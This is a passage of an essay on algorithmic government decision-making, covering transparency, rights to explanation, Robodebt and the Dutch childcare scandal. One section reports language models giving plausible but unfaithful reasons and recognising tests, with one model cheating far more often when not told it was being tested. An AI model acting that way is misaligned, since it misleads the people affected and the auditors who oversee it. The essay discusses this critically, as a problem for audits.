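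*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) nearly reverses the premise. It argues that American government had already become too complex for outsiders to judge the substance of its decisions, so they checked instead whether agencies had followed the right procedure. AI could restore some understanding by helping people comment on proposed rules or get a decision reviewed, and by directing legislators to the agency choices that matter to their work. The article also warns of manipulation, fake grassroots campaigns and unequal access to the tools. If it is right about government's existing complexity, a fair test of the second premise would compare algorithms with the bureaucracy people actually have, much as Chomanski recommends.

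Participation is also possible without much comprehension. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compares official documents from two American local governments. In Oakland, California, the city council must approve any surveillance technology before the city acquires it, and a privacy commission must review it first. Residents can thus influence whether the police get a camera network without knowing how its software recognises a number plate. Allegheny County's FAQ instead presents participation as something the institution produces. The comparison covers only official documents, so it can't establish how much influence residents have in practice.

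Even when people vote on whether to buy a system, they get no say in individual cases. *Democratic self-government and the algocratic shortcut* argues that governing by algorithm gives people less voice in politics and fewer opportunities for civic engagement. The government also loses internal dissent. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), a liberal state depends on officials who disagree with one another and sometimes resist. If a president ordered an unlawful purge of the benefit rolls, some caseworkers would delay or refuse, but a program would carry it out by evening, even if it were perfectly transparent.

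The objection in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue 2025) has the least to do with opacity. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI that decides better than any human or group of humans. His own objection is that such rule would deny a people, as opposed to individuals, an adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, a country that abolished slavery on an AI's instructions would have done the right thing but would have little to be proud of. This is a reason to value democracy even if the AI's decisions can be explained perfectly, though it may matter little to the people who were enslaved.

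### Why Danaher rejects simple remedies

Morozov wanted to politicise systems like these and, if necessary, sabotage them. Danaher thinks this would be hard across the whole of government, because the technology that collects the data is everywhere and people have stopped noticing it. He also thinks it would have moral drawbacks. A tax office that dismantled its program would catch fewer evaders, leaving less money for public services.

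It might also become less fair. Danaher discusses Zarsky's suggestion that a program could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that some of the unease about automation may come from a privileged majority who expect human officials to favour them. He doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into code, but he thinks careful design might reduce the problem.

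He defines resistance as dismantling everything, and these drawbacks count against doing that. But a government could also resist selectively, for example by keeping the program that balances its electricity grid and scrapping the one that stops housing payments.

Danaher next looks for ways to keep the algorithms and restore participation. He doubts that human review or personal AI assistants would be enough, partly because both could leave citizens dependent on experts. In 2013 he had proposed using drugs or brain implants to help people take in more information and reason with less bias, but he now finds this unpersuasive. Modest enhancement might prevent rule by a human elite by raising more people to the level of the cleverest humans, but even they can't follow a calculation over billions of data points. Merging human minds with the algorithms might make the algorithms easier to understand,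 but it is speculative, and he isn't sure that people would remain separate individuals who could participate.

"Sousveillance", or watching from below, is when citizens record the authorities. Its leading advocate, Steve Mann, argues that this lets people confront officials with documentary evidence instead of just their word. A recording would help a claimant whose caseworker had insulted her. But if the caseworker had only read a fraud flag from a screen, the recording wouldn't show where the flag came from.

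Danaher thinks the most viable remedy is to legally permit only systems that the ablest people can understand, and to use enhancement to bring everyone else up to their level. He is pessimistic about it because the enhancements don't exist and would have to reach everyone, along with a great deal of education. He is less pessimistic in his 2020 chapter on freedom, where he finds gains as well as losses.

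The legal half of the combination could achieve more alone than he allows. He adds enhancement because people who can't examine a program themselves must trust the experts who explain it. But a claimant who hears that her payment stopped because of a shared bank account can answer without enhancement. She needs a rule against stopping payments for reasons the office can't state, and someone independent who can check that the stated reason is the true one.

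## What kind of transparency would help

Whether an office can obey a rule against unexplained refusals depends on what keeps it from giving its reasons. Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company or agency may keep its program secret on purpose. The people affected by the program may lack the skill to read code. Or the program may reach its results in ways that people can't easily follow, as often happens with machine learning.

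Legislators can end secrecy by requiring disclosure to the public or, where publication would help people cheat, to an auditor who keeps the details confidential. Schools could teach more people to program, but a claimant gets help sooner from a welfare adviser or someone else who already has the skill and works for her. If machine learning makes a program hard to understand, an agency can use a simpler model, which may be less accurate, or judge the program by its results.

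### Four answers to one refusal

Suppose the woman who shares a bank account with her mother applies for housing benefit. A program gives her claim a fraud score of 0.71, and the office refuses every claim that scores above 0.65. When she complains, the office could answer in four ways.

It could publish the code. With machine learning, the code mostly describes how the program learned, while what it learned is stored in a long list of numbers. She would need a statistician to interpret the numbers, and the statistician would probably need the data as well. An outsider might still find a plain mistake, such as the program counting her mother's pension as her income.

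The office could explain the decision to her by saying that the shared account added 0.12 to her score, so without it she would have scored 0.59 and passed. She could then tell the office about her mother's dementia.

Transparency could cover the whole system, including the data it uses, how often it is wrong and whom it refuses. If people learn that the system refuses family carers three times as often as other applicants, a carer who was refused knows that her problem is common, and a carers' charity can campaign about it.

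Finally, it could justify the system's aims. Suppose the program refuses 1,000 claims a year at the present threshold, 400 of them genuine. With a threshold of 0.80, it would refuse 400 claims, 60 of them genuine, but 260 more fraudulent claims would get through. Publishing these figures would help explain the system. To justify the lower threshold, an official would have to argue that stopping those 260 fraudulent claims is worth 340 more wrongful refusals.

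In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk distinguishes explanation from justification. A causal explanation describes why an outcome came about, while a justification defends it by some moral, political or legal standard. The claimant might understand exactly why the office refused her and still think it had no good reason to.

### England's exam grades

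In 2020 the British government cancelled England's A-level exams, which largely decide university places, because of Covid-19. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to award grades instead. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the algorithm ignored the predictions. It calculated how many of each grade the school should get from the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the current pupils' past exam results. It then gave out those grades in order of rank. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in chemistry for three years, its best chemistry pupil was unlikely to get it in 2020, however good she was.

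A school's past results are a poor guide to grades in very small classes, so Ofqual relied on teachers' predictions for those classes. These predictions tended to be generous, and private schools have more small classes.

Ofqual published its method in a report of more than 300 pages on the day pupils got their grades. Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they expected, Pamuk writes, and good pupils at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. Pupils protested in the streets. Four days after the grades came out, the government abandoned the algorithm and gave pupils their teachers' predictions unless the algorithm's grade was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned, and the most senior civil servant at the education department left.

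None of Burrell's three sources of opacity explains this collapse. Ofqual had disclosed the method, which didn't use machine learning, and plenty of outsiders could follow it. People turned against the algorithm partly because they understood it. The disclosure came too late for anyone to change the grades before they came out, and pupils could not appeal against their teachers' rankings.

Pamuk thinks the government's account of its aims was what worked here. Officials had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the overall results close to those of earlier years, and the public could trace how this had penalised particular schools and hold particular people responsible. This may give the official account too much credit, since pupils who had just lost their university places would have been furious without hearing about grade inflation. The aim was also defensible, because under the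 teachers' predictions the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter to nearly two-fifths. But the case supports Pamuk's view that a lawful and well-documented system can still fail when the public judges whether it is fair.

### Against explanations for individuals

Pamuk is sceptical of counterfactual explanations, the remedy that computer scientists have developed most eagerly. A counterfactual explanation tells a person which facts about her would have to change for her to get a different result. For example, the office might say that the claimant would have passed without the shared account. Defenders argue that these explanations give people a way to reverse bad decisions and so to plan their lives. Such explanations also require no access to the program's workings.

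Pamuk accepts that such an explanation increases a person's power to get what she wants, but argues that it also increases the state's power over her. She has to take the advice on trust because she can't see the reasoning behind it. Most methods produce only a few of the possible counterfactuals, and some produce only one, so whoever designs the method influences what she does next. If the office tells the claimant to close the shared account, she may well close it because she needs somewhere to live, and her mother's bills may then go unpaid. Perhaps a letter from her mother's doctor would have worked just as well, but the office didn't suggest it.

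The stakes are higher in child protection. Pamuk imagines a risk program that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as give up alcohol or move house. They could hardly refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. Human social workers make similar demands, but parents can argue with them. Parents who comply also make the program's predictions more accurate, which makes the program harder to reform.

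Another of Pamuk's cases is "Catch and Revoke", a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and it reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. If the department told a student which phrases had led it to revoke her visa, other students would learn to avoid those phrases. The public would still not know how officials had defined support for terrorism or how many mistaken revocations they were willing to accept.

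Technical transparency has a different drawback in that it shifts power to experts, who often come from the companies that sell the systems. To explain a complex model, experts often build a simpler one that imitates it, and they have to decide which parts to imitate closely. Few citizens or officials can check that work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the program that scores reports of child neglect. It published its method and much of its data, and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the program is biased against Black families, and Pamuk complains that county officials never defended their choices in a forum accessible to the affected families.

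Pamuk therefore wants "system-level justifications". The officials who buy and use a system would have to defend its purpose, what it optimises, how well its designers trained it to do that, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. They would do so in public hearings, legislatures and other places where people can question them and impose consequences.

This depends on the public caring, as Pamuk acknowledges. People who claim housing benefit are fewer and less popular than England's pupils, whose parents vote. A majority might hear that the program wrongly refuses 400 claimants a year and accept this as a way to catch cheats. Even if the public took the claimant's side, a hearing next spring would be too late to help her pay this month's rent.

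### For an individual right

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh starts with the person affected by an institution's decision. In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept it private, so teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why.

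Vredenburgh argues that such people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected. This interest matters most in institutions that people can't avoid and that hold power over them. Since people can't advocate for themselves without knowing the rules and the reasons for them, they have a right to know both, provided that supplying this information isn't too burdensome.

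That proviso determines what the right contains. Tracing how a program reached each decision would be expensive and often useless, so Vredenburgh asks for a high-level description of the rules. An Australian program for detecting overpaid benefits shows how useful such a description can be. The program spread a person's annual income evenly over the fortnights. If a fruit picker earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, the program would record 1,000 dollars for every fortnight and conclude that she had been overpaid in the months when she had no work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people in her position could show that their debts were wrong without an explanation of the decisions in their own cases.

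Understanding the rules can still take expertise. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, so Vredenburgh would include free help from experts in the right to an explanation. Caseworkers used to give welfare claimants this kind of help. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call to ask which form they had forgotten to sign.

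Pamuk's criticism of counterfactuals mostly doesn't apply to Vredenburgh, who also doesn't think the right to an explanation is a right to counterfactuals and wants people to receive the reasons behind the rules. The two differ over who can demand an answer. Vredenburgh's proposal lets one unpopular claimant insist on reasons when nobody else cares, while Pamuk's makes officials answer for things that no single refusal reveals, such as the 400 genuine claims. The claimant needs Vredenburgh's proposal to get her own case reopened, and Pamuk's if the threshold is ever to change. Individual explanations can also supply evidence for the public debate, because an adviser who sees fifty letters that mention shared accounts can spot the pattern.

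Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases a right to have either a decision or a whole system explained is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of getting what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas. This objection doesn't apply to Vredenburgh's version of the right, which applies equally to bureaucracies that don't use computers.

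Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right to an explanation. The shared account is one such case, since an audit of the program's overall accuracy would never reveal the mother's dementia. Nobody knows how rare these cases are, partly because people who aren't given reasons often don't find out that the office made a mistake.

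### Reasons written by a language model

Giving reasons for decisions used to take a lot of work, but language models have made it easy. An office could have one write every refused applicant a clear, polite letter. However, a model can write a convincing reason even if that reason had nothing to do with the decision. Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the reasoning directly and the available tests can disagree.

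One approach is to ask whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, for example about a patient of a different age, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

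score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the score would be 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or about 27%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped predictors more than explanations other models wrote for the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings.

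But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one example, a model had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, and its stated reason was a preference for not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A citizen who read only the first explanation would have wrongly believed that the model followed the principle it stated.

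A more direct test is to add whatever information the model's stated reason identifies as missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose among short profiles of films and people and give a reason for rejecting one. If the reason was that a profile left out a director's death, for example, Rastogi added a sentence about it and ran the choice again. In one of three sets of trials, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, but in the other two it did not. In a pilot, nearly a third of the specific reasons described facts as missing that were already in the profile.

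An office could test its letters in the same way. If a letter gives a missing proof of address as the reason for a decision, staff can add the proof and run the claim again. They would have to do this several times, because language models can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of faithfulness for ignoring this variation, and adds that asking a model to explain itself may change its decision.

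The safest arrangement is probably for one system to make the decision and another to explain it. If a simple program with known rules decides, and a language model only writes the letter explaining the rule in plain words, anyone can compare the letter with the rule. If the language model also makes the decision, the letter is evidence about the reasons but can't be taken as a record of them.

### Systems that recognise a test

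Independent audits avoid the problem of false reasons by examining what a system does. This works only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, and some systems don't. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Recent language models can detect tests without being programmed to.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, and reports that it has increased as models have become more capable. Awareness alone would do no harm if models behaved the same either way, but some evidence suggests that they don't. In a small experiment that its author calls very tentative, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave a model a task on which it could cheat. It cheated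 in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a test of behaviour.

Auditors can't fully rely on watching the system at work either. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

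This matters for offices that let language models judge claims. It does not affect a fraud score that adds up weighted signals, because such a program cannot detect when it is being tested. Auditors of offices that use language models should prefer samples of real decisions to invented test cases, and should compare the two where they can.

### An assistant of one's own

In 2016, Danaher doubted that it would be enough to give citizens AI assistants to interpret the systems that govern them. The idea of such assistants was mostly speculative then, but now the woman with the shared account could photograph her refusal letter and ask a chatbot what it means.

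An assistant is a good remedy for lack of skill. It can explain the statute in plain words, find the deadline for an appeal and draft the appeal. If the office has published its code, the assistant can read that too. It could give many people something like the help Kyle Behm got from his father.

An assistant helps much less with Burrell's other two sources of opacity, secrecy and complexity. If the office withholds the reasons for the score, the assistant can only guess at them, and a plausible guess may lead the claimant to dispute the wrong thing. An assistant with access to a complex fraud program could test it by changing one input at a time, but it can't do that with only a claimant's letter. Claimants therefore still need disclosure, which assistants make more valuable.

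Danaher's worry about dependence also remains, because a claimant who can't check the office's program can't easily check her assistant either. Chatbots' advice to voters before the 2026 midterms was often wrong or out of date. The same company might also supply both the office's system and the claimant's assistant. Vredenburgh sensibly suggests that AI systems could act as the free experts for lower-stakes decisions that hand out benefits, such as a single job application, while people who face serious harm or the loss of an entitlement should have a stronger claim to a human. Someone whose housing claim is refused belongs in the second group.

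An assistant also gives citizens no say in a proposed system unless somebody asks for their comments and has to take them into account.

### What the law requires

European law goes furthest towards giving individuals a right to transparency. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to explanation, as *Explanation and the right to explanation* notes.

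The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit company's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the secret against her rights.

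The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is the counterfactual explanation that Pamuk distrusts. It would help her correct an error, but wouldn't oblige anyone to defend how the company scores people.

The ruling concerns decisions that are automated in the law's sense. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess claims for public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 delays the main rules for these systems until December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different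 chapter from those rules, but it applies only to systems that they classify as high-risk. Until they start, an office could argue that the right has nothing to apply to.

For feeds, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, and why some count for more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. The second duty probably helps users more, because they can switch to another feed without understanding the first one. Users who read that past activity matters more than recency still don't know how the company measures either, or why it chose that order.

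Public registers of algorithms come closest to explaining whole systems. A typical entry names a program, the body that uses it, its purpose and its data. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers in 2020, and the Dutch national government followed in 2022. Registers have been far from complete. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), counted 433 AI systems across 70 public bodies and found only 5% of them in the national register. The British government made entries compulsory for its departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records by January 2025 (*Use of AI in Government*, 2025).

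Both registers have grown since then. But a missing entry does more harm than one with little detail, because a claimant who doesn't know that a program scored her has no reason to ask how it works.

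## Who answers for an algorithm's decisions, and whether human review works

A claimant who finds the benefits office's fraud program in a public register knows which program scored her, but to get anything changed, she needs someone who has to answer for the refusal. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. So to find out whether an office is accountable, you have to ask who answers to whom, for what, and what consequences they can face.

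Before the office had its program, a caseworker read each claim, decided it and signed the letter. Her supervisor could correct her, a tribunal could overturn her decision, and the minister answered to parliament for the whole office. With the program, more people have a part in each decision.

| Who | Answers for | Answers to | Possible consequences | What the program changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
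| Minister | The policy and its legality | Parliament and voters | Loss of office | She can blame a fault that officials never reported to her |
| Agency head | Buying the program and setting its threshold | The minister, auditors and courts | Dismissal, or an order to repay | He may not know how a score comes about |
| Supplier | Building what the contract specifies | The agency | Loss of the contract | It has the technical facts but owes the claimant nothing |
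| Caseworker | Handling the claim | Her supervisor and the tribunal | Discipline, or a reversed decision | She signs a refusal that she didn't work out herself |

If the program wrongly refuses a thousand people, the caseworker can say she followed the score, the supplier can say it built what the agency ordered, the agency head can say he relied on the supplier's tests, and the minister can say she relied on the agency head. All four may be telling the truth. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and it predates computers. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish writes that blame often falls on the person nearest the accident, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

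### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think learning machines create a new problem for assigning responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. A learning machine keeps changing its own rules after its makers release it, so neither they nor its operators can fully predict or control what it does. Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible for some of its actions.

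But a person can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict how it will turn out. A man who leaves his gate open when he owns a bad-tempered dog is responsible if it bites a visitor, even though he couldn't have known which one. In the same way, an office that lets an unpredictable program stop people's payments is responsible for that choice. There is a gap in responsibility only where nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm.

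Danaher identified a narrower gap in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). People who have suffered a wrong want to see a culprit punished. A machine isn't an appropriate target for punishment, and its makers may not have done anything bad enough to deserve it. Legislators can make an agency compensate people for every wrongful refusal, regardless of who was at fault, but they can't make anyone deserve blame.

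People often cite two scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands, as examples of what happens when governments hand decisions to algorithms. Official inquiries into both have established in unusual detail who did what.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian program, mentioned earlier, that spread people's annual income evenly over the year. The government used it from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

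1. The program took a person's annual pay from tax office records.
2. It divided that figure by the 26 fortnights in the year.
3. It compared the average with the pay she had reported for each fortnight in which she received benefit.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she had not under-reported her pay.
5. If she couldn't, the department demanded money back.

The fruit picker earns $26,000 in half the year's fortnights and claims benefit in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of pay above $100. She correctly received $500, but someone earning $1,000 would have been entitled to only $50. The program therefore finds an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 for the year, although she owes nothing.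 It also underestimates her pay in the fortnights when she worked, but this can't cancel the error because she claimed no benefit then.

Officials had previously averaged people's income only in limited circumstances and often with their agreement, according to a passage from the Royal Commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. The new scheme averaged income automatically unless the person supplied other information that the department accepted. Some of the alleged debts went back to 2010–11, so people had to find old payslips, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026) reports that Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017.

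In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. Some people told the court they had contemplated suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after a demand for money he did not owe.

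The judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, since many people on benefits have casual or part-time work. But he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and said a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the Department of Social Services had advised against the plan on legal grounds before the cabinet's spending committee approved it in March 2015. The proposal shown to ministers mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave him a misleading account of the advice. He concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and it continued for more than two years afterwards.

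In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the responsible minister in early 2015 and later became prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions from the Commission's hearings could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

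The victims have done better in the civil courts. Besides the refunds, they received about $112 million in a first settlement. Their lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new information, and in June 2026 the court approved another $475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share, an average of $3,800 each. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and, from mid-2028, to start paying people who asked for an individual assessment.

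The algorithm was a division sum, and it worked as its designers intended. The law was mostly sound too, since it required officials to look at what people earned in each fortnight. The officials failed, and so did the ministers who didn't ask enough questions. Matthias's gap did not arise, because the program didn't learn from data and the harm was easy to foresee. When the social policy scholar Peter Whiteford first suspected in 2017 that the department was averaging incomes, he thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

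Automation applied the same shortcut to far more people than an officer working by hand would have reached. An officer might also have noticed that a student's summer job didn't last all year.

Accountability for Robodebt broke down because the people meant to question it got false or incomplete answers, and because the consequences came late or not at all. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended having a body audit automated decisions, and publishing the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also recommended allowing disciplinary findings against agency heads who have already left.

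### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the authority's risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores and, by one account in the AI Incident Database, hastily marked many of them as fraudulent.

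The Dutch data protection authority called the use of second nationality "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper", according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax authority should have deleted this information in 2014 but still held it for 1.4 million people in 2018. Poorer families also got higher scores. Households with incomes below €20,000 received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*. This figure alone doesn't prove bias, because poorer families receive larger allowances and so can be overpaid by more, but it does show that they had to live with the model's mistakes.

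A high score only led to a check. Parents were ruined by the repayment demands that could follow. If a parent received €12,000 for the year and could not prove that she had paid €600 of her own share of the childcare bill, the tax authority would demand the whole €12,000 back. It held that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could ask for a smaller amount. The statute had not changed, so the harshness came partly from how officials and judges had read it.

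Many victims never had a high score. Fraud teams also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of every family that used them.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had contributed to an "unparalleled wrong", according to DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned the following month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March and stayed in office, which suggests that a resignation may have few consequences for those who resign.

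A second inquiry, reported in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), looked for the causes. It found that the law treated small mistakes as fraud, that courts knew how devastating the results were and ignored them, and that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for toughness. It also found that recovered money helped pay for the fraud checks, which encouraged officials to look for fraud "even where none existed". The committee warned that the same thing could happen again.

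By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 people as victims, according to answers to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion, and the government hopes to finish paying parents by the end of 2027.

The recovery operation has itself missed victims and court deadlines. Its quick first check did not recognise 14,805 parents who were accepted after a full assessment, about a third of all recognised victims. Judges have ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it missed the date 14,083 times. At the end of 2025, it still had 8,703 objections to settle.

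The algorithm, the law and the officials all failed, but they did different kinds of damage. The repayment rule did more than the model to make the scandal a catastrophe, because it would have ruined families even if the model had been perfectly fair. The model helped determine which families were ruined. Under a proportionate repayment rule, a biased model would still have subjected people with foreign roots to more checks, but most would have lost a few hundred euros at worst.

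The dispute over Dutch tax algorithms continues. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) discusses reports that the data protection authority considers more than 50 of the algorithms now in use unlawful. The tax authority thinks this is exaggerated, because the regulator only "questions" in its letter whether the algorithms comply.

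### The SyRI ruling

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against one Dutch system before it could cause a scandal of that size. The system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), linked records from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups brought the case, and the court found that SyRI violated the right to private life. The government did not appeal.

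The government had refused to show the judges how SyRI worked. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), it disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators and data that went into it. The court warned that without more information it could not rule out discrimination against poor people or migrants. Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic power and the fragility of accountability* rightly takes the case as a sign that judges struggle to review what they can't see, but these judges held the secrecy against the government. The claimants did not have to prove that any particular score was wrong, which no outsider could have done.

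### What a flag is worth

Even a good fraud check produces weak evidence against any one person. Suppose 1% of an office's million claimants are committing fraud. Its program catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claimants.

| | Claimants | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 49,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 |

Of the 58,500 people the program flags, 9,000 are committing fraud, or about 15%. A caseworker who opens twenty flagged files will on average find three fraudsters and seventeen honest people. The program is still useful, because without it she would have to open a hundred files on average to find one fraudster. But while a flag justifies looking at a file, it is a poor reason to stop a payment.

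Whether the review works then depends on how carefully the caseworker checks each file. The office needs about 18 full-time caseworkers if each file takes half an hour, but only two if each takes three minutes. A manager who bought the program to save money will be tempted to hire two.

Suppose competent caseworkers clear 80% of the honest claimants and wrongly clear 10% of the fraudulent ones. They still refuse 9,900 honest claimants and 8,100 fraudulent ones. More than half the refusals are wrong, even though both a seemingly accurate program and a caseworker checked every file.

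If the office then treats all 18,000 refusals as proven fraud and trains the next version of the program on them, that version will learn to flag more people like the 9,900.

### Danaher's doubts about human review

Human review is nevertheless the most common remedy that lawmakers propose. Danaher has two doubts about it.

Human reviewers may be unable to follow the system, because whatever makes it opaque to claimants can make it opaque to them too. Legislators could require systems that people can interpret, but Danaher thinks this may be very hard once opaque systems are in place.

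The other doubt is that few citizens could review even an interpretable system themselves, and judges would need experts to explain it to them. Neither citizens nor judges would have the confidence to challenge what the experts said. Danaher fears that rule by algorithm would give way to rule by a new class of people who understand algorithms.

Both doubts are about reviewing the program, but a person can often review a decision without understanding the program. A clerk with the fruit picker's payslips could see that the picker earned nothing in the fortnights when she claimed, and could cancel the debt without knowing that the computer had divided by 26. A caseworker can also find out who owns a shared bank account without knowing how much the account added to a fraud score.

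This works only when facts can settle the matter, as a payslip can settle what somebody earned last March. No document can prove that a prisoner will not reoffend or that a child will be safe at home next year. For predictions like these, a reviewer has only her own judgment to weigh against the score, and Danaher's first doubt is much stronger.

In a proposal Danaher discusses, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Jason Schultz would give people notice that an algorithm has singled them out, a chance to see and dispute the evidence, and an appeal to an impartial adjudicator. This brings in the claimant, who usually knows more about her own life than the caseworker does or the program's data show. These protections would not have been enough in the Netherlands, where parents went to court and lost because the judges accepted the rule that was ruining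 them.

### How reviewers behave

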